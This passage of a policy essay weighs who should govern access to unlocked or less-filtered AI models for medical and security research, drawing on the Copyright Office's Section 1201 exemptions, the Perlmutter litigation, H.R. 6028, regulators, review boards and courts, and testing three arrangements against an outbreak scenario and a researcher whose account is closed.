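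The trial judge, Timothy Kelly, sided with the government at the early stages. On 10 September 2025 the appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, barred officials from interfering with Perlmutter's work during her appeal (*Perlmutter v. Blanche*, 2025). The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order in October 2025, and the justices declined on 30 June 2026 (CBS News, *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now*, 2026).

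The appeal is still going on. On 31 August Perlmutter asked the appeals court to overturn Kelly's refusal to protect her job, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Cook* (Robertson, 2026, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*). That case concerned Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports that the administration says Cook's temporary protection does not entitle Perlmutter to stay. The court had not scheduled a hearing by 8 September, and Perlmutter was still Register on 7 December.

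The outcome could affect the exemptions due in October 2027, which the Register recommends and the Librarian adopts. If the government wins, the president could replace a Register who was about to recommend something he disliked. If the courts decide that Blanche was never lawfully acting Librarian, an opponent might challenge any exemption he signed. An applicant with a safety-related request would have to spend a year on the procedure, and both officials might change before it ended.

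### H.R. 6028

Congress could reorganize the Office before the courts finish. The House passed H.R. 6028 by voice vote on 8 June 2026. The bill would take the Office out of the Library of Congress and let the president appoint the Register with the Senate's consent. It would also give the Register the Librarian's power to adopt Section 1201 exemptions, so the official who hears the evidence would make the final decision.

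Supporters say that much of the Office's work is executive, according to Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026). Mullin objects that each administration would pick a Register who shared its views and that copyright industries would lobby harder over the choice. Bob Goodlatte, who proposed a similar change in 2017 when he chaired the House Judiciary Committee, has already lobbied for Disney around the new bill. Opponents also complain that the House held no hearings on the bill.

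Joseph Morelle, a senior House Democrat, said he was satisfied after negotiators added a transition period and let the Office keep using the Library's support services. He has also supported Perlmutter's appeal in court. His brief with Raskin, *Brief of Ranking Member of the Committee on House Administration Joseph Morelle* (Morelle and Raskin, 2026), relies on an 1839 Supreme Court decision that a president has no power to remove an officer whom he does not appoint. Future Registers could not use that argument if H.R. 6028 became law, because the president would appoint them.

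The bill needs support from both parties to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. It was apparently still pending on 18 November, when the notes to the Future Knowledge podcast episode *The Future of the Library of Congress* referred to "proposals to restructure" the Library. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

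### Regulators and AI institutes

A sector regulator such as the FDA understands the work an exemption would allow. It can compare the danger of a modified model with the danger of going without one, as it did when it supported independent repair of medical devices. It also has inspectors, formal appeals and emergency powers.

The FDA's record in early 2020 shows the danger of slow approval. American laboratories that had developed their own tests for the new coronavirus needed emergency authorisation to use them, while a faulty component made the government's test unreliable in many places. On 29 February the agency began letting qualified laboratories use tests they had validated while it reviewed their applications. The economist Alex Tabarrok uses the phrase "invisible graveyard" for people who die because a regulator delays a useful product. Officials seldom have to answer for these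 deaths because the victims are hard to identify.

The FDA's authority is also too narrow to cover many users. The agency regulates medical devices, and a laboratory that fine-tunes a model for basic research may not be making one. The federal programme that already registers laboratories to hold dangerous pathogens would be a closer fit for work on those pathogens. Security teams would need another agency.

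AI security institutes could supply the knowledge of models that these regulators lack. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested open-weight models, and neither sells AI models. Dario Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing before release would need testers like these. Their measurements could help a regulator decide which models need tamper resistance and whether a particular method works.

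The two institutes are less suited to vetting people. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge is little help in judging whether a hospital's staff are honest, and neither institute runs an appeals system for rejected users. Both also depend partly on developers for early access to models, and they belong to governments whose priorities change. The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025 and gave it a new mission.

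### Review boards and courts

Universities already use boards to approve research on human subjects. US federal rules require at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. A similar board could decide whether a project needs an unlocked model, with members such as a virologist, a security specialist and a representative of the public. It would know the applicant better than a distant agency would. But it might be too lenient with a colleague who has a large grant, so someone would have to inspect the board.

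A board can instead hear appeals against developers' decisions. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and accepts the board's rulings on individual posts as binding. This gives the board some independence, though Meta can ignore its wider recommendations. An AI developer could set up a similar board to hear appeals over account closures and rejected applications, preferably with other developers so that no single company funds it.

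The Copyright Office's small-claims tribunal, the Copyright Claims Board, is a model for keeping appeals cheap. It has received more than 2,000 claims, and most of the people who use it represent themselves. But respondents can opt out, and about 30% do. An appeals board for AI access would be of little use if the developer could opt out whenever it expected to lose.

Courts do best on independence. The judges who protected Perlmutter's position did not need the president's approval, and they published their order. But the order came four months after her dismissal, and the Supreme Court took another eight months to deal with the government's request to suspend it. The manufacturers' challenge to the medical repair exemption took more than four years. Judges can correct an unfair procedure or an unlawful rule, but they work too slowly to vet laboratories during an outbreak.

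### Congress

Only Congress can give a regulator new powers, force developers to accept outside appeals, or change the ban on tools for breaking locks. It can also decide how much risk the public should bear, which is not a technical question. Morelle and Raskin argue that the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to organise the federal government. That is a good reason for Congress to choose who decides, but not for Congress to handle applications itself.

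Congress can take years to act on copyright recommendations. The Copyright Office recommended a small-claims tribunal in 2013, and Congress created one in 2020. A 2015 report on music licensing led to a law in 2018. The permanent Section 1201 exemptions that Perlmutter requested this year date from a 2017 report, and Congress still has not enacted them. A law that listed particular models or dangerous abilities would be out of date long before Congress amended it. Congress would do better to set the criteria and leave the list to a regulator.

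### Weights published abroad

A US regulator can give orders to Amazon, but not to Z.ai in China. It could forbid American companies to host or use GLM-5.3, but copies would remain available elsewhere. The United States had this problem with encryption in the 1990s. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case, and by then PGP had spread around the world despite export controls.

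National rules bind some people much more tightly than others. A hospital will probably obey a ban on unlocked foreign models because it is licensed, easy to find and has legal advice, but a criminal group with a rented server may not. A regulator therefore has to consider which unlocked models are already available abroad before deciding whether a domestic lock is worth its drawbacks.

A government that controls access to a large market has some influence over foreign developers. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Developers that want European customers therefore have a reason to comply, but a developer that simply publishes a file and has no business in Europe has less reason to.

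Hosted models raise the opposite problem, because one country's decision can take effect everywhere. The US order against Mythos 5 in June 2026 cut off customers both in the US and abroad, and its partial reversal helped only American organisations. A hospital in Lisbon had no say in that decision and no obvious way to appeal. Governments could reduce the problem by recognising each other's vetted laboratories. ISO 15189, the international quality standard for medical laboratories, could be a starting point, although it would need extra checks on security and staff.

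### Three ways to divide the decision

Under the first arrangement, a regulator decides which kinds of work are permitted, and accredited institutions vet the users. The regulator might allow clinical diagnosis of dangerous bacteria on hosted models with relaxed filters, but require registration and secure computers for anyone who holds unlocked weights. A hospital or university would check its own staff and projects, and the regulator would inspect a sample of those checks. An AI security institute would test the models. The developer would have to serve approved users, but could suspend one for 48 hours if it had evidence of misuse, after which an independent panel would decide whether the suspension should continue.

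The second arrangement leaves the initial decision with the developer and adds an outside appeals board. The developer would publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and agree in advance to follow the board's rulings. Auditors could check whether the developer did so. Companies could set this up by contract, without waiting for Congress.

Under the third option, Congress writes a permanent exemption for good-faith research and medical work, so nobody has to apply, and courts settle disputes afterwards. This works best where the obstacle is a lawsuit or a licence, as it may be for a researcher who modifies a downloaded model. It is a poor way to release weights that developers have kept secret, because a court could not undo a mistaken release.

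### An urgent outbreak

Suppose a hospital laboratory finds the same unfamiliar bacterium in six intensive care patients on a Friday evening. The staff want a model to help them work out that night which drugs might still kill it, and they want to fine-tune the model over the weekend on new sequences from the bacterium.

With a regulator and accredited institutions, the hospital's staff could start at once. The hospital would have vetted them months earlier, and outbreak diagnosis would already be a permitted class. They could notify the regulator on Monday, much as laboratories could use their own coronavirus tests after the FDA changed its policy. If the hospital had not joined the scheme, a public health agency could vouch for it and get it temporary access to a hosted model. The fine-tuning could run on the developer's servers if the hospital's privacy rules allowed it.

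The arrangement would fail if the regulator had mistakenly left this kind of work off its list and nobody was available to correct it. Federal offices sometimes close, as when Copyright Office staff could not process registrations from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not approved funding. A sensible rule would give an accredited hospital monitored access to a hosted model if the regulator had not answered within a few hours, but the lack of an answer should never lead to the release of unlocked weights.

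A developer acting alone might be even faster, if it knew the hospital and had someone on duty. If the developer refused, an appeals board that met the following week would be too late. A permanent legal exemption would protect the staff from a lawsuit, but the developer's filter would still block their questions.

### A researcher with embarrassing findings

Suppose a university researcher shows that a lock advertised to withstand 10,000 training steps fails after 300. The developer accuses her of breaking its terms and closes her account a week before she planned to test the next version.

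If the developer makes the first decision, it is judging its own critic. The appeals board could overrule it, but the new version might be on sale by then. The rules should therefore keep her account open during the appeal unless the developer shows the board evidence of immediate danger. The appeals court likewise kept Perlmutter in office while it considered her case.

Vetting by institutions protects a researcher better than vetting by the developer, because the developer can't reject her for what she found. But her university may depend on the developer for grants or free computing time, and could quietly withdraw its approval. She should be able to apply through another accredited institution, and the regulator should publish how many approvals each institution withdraws and why.

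A permanent legal exemption would help her most if the model has open weights. She could download the next version, test it on the university's computers and publish the result without anyone's permission. With a hosted model she would still need an account, so the law would have to stop developers both from suing her and from closing her account in retaliation.

The arrangement with a regulator and accredited institutions handles both cases best, but it needs legislation and would be the most expensive to run. Developers could adopt outside appeals much sooner. The six companies about to hire auditors could begin by asking them to review rejected applications.
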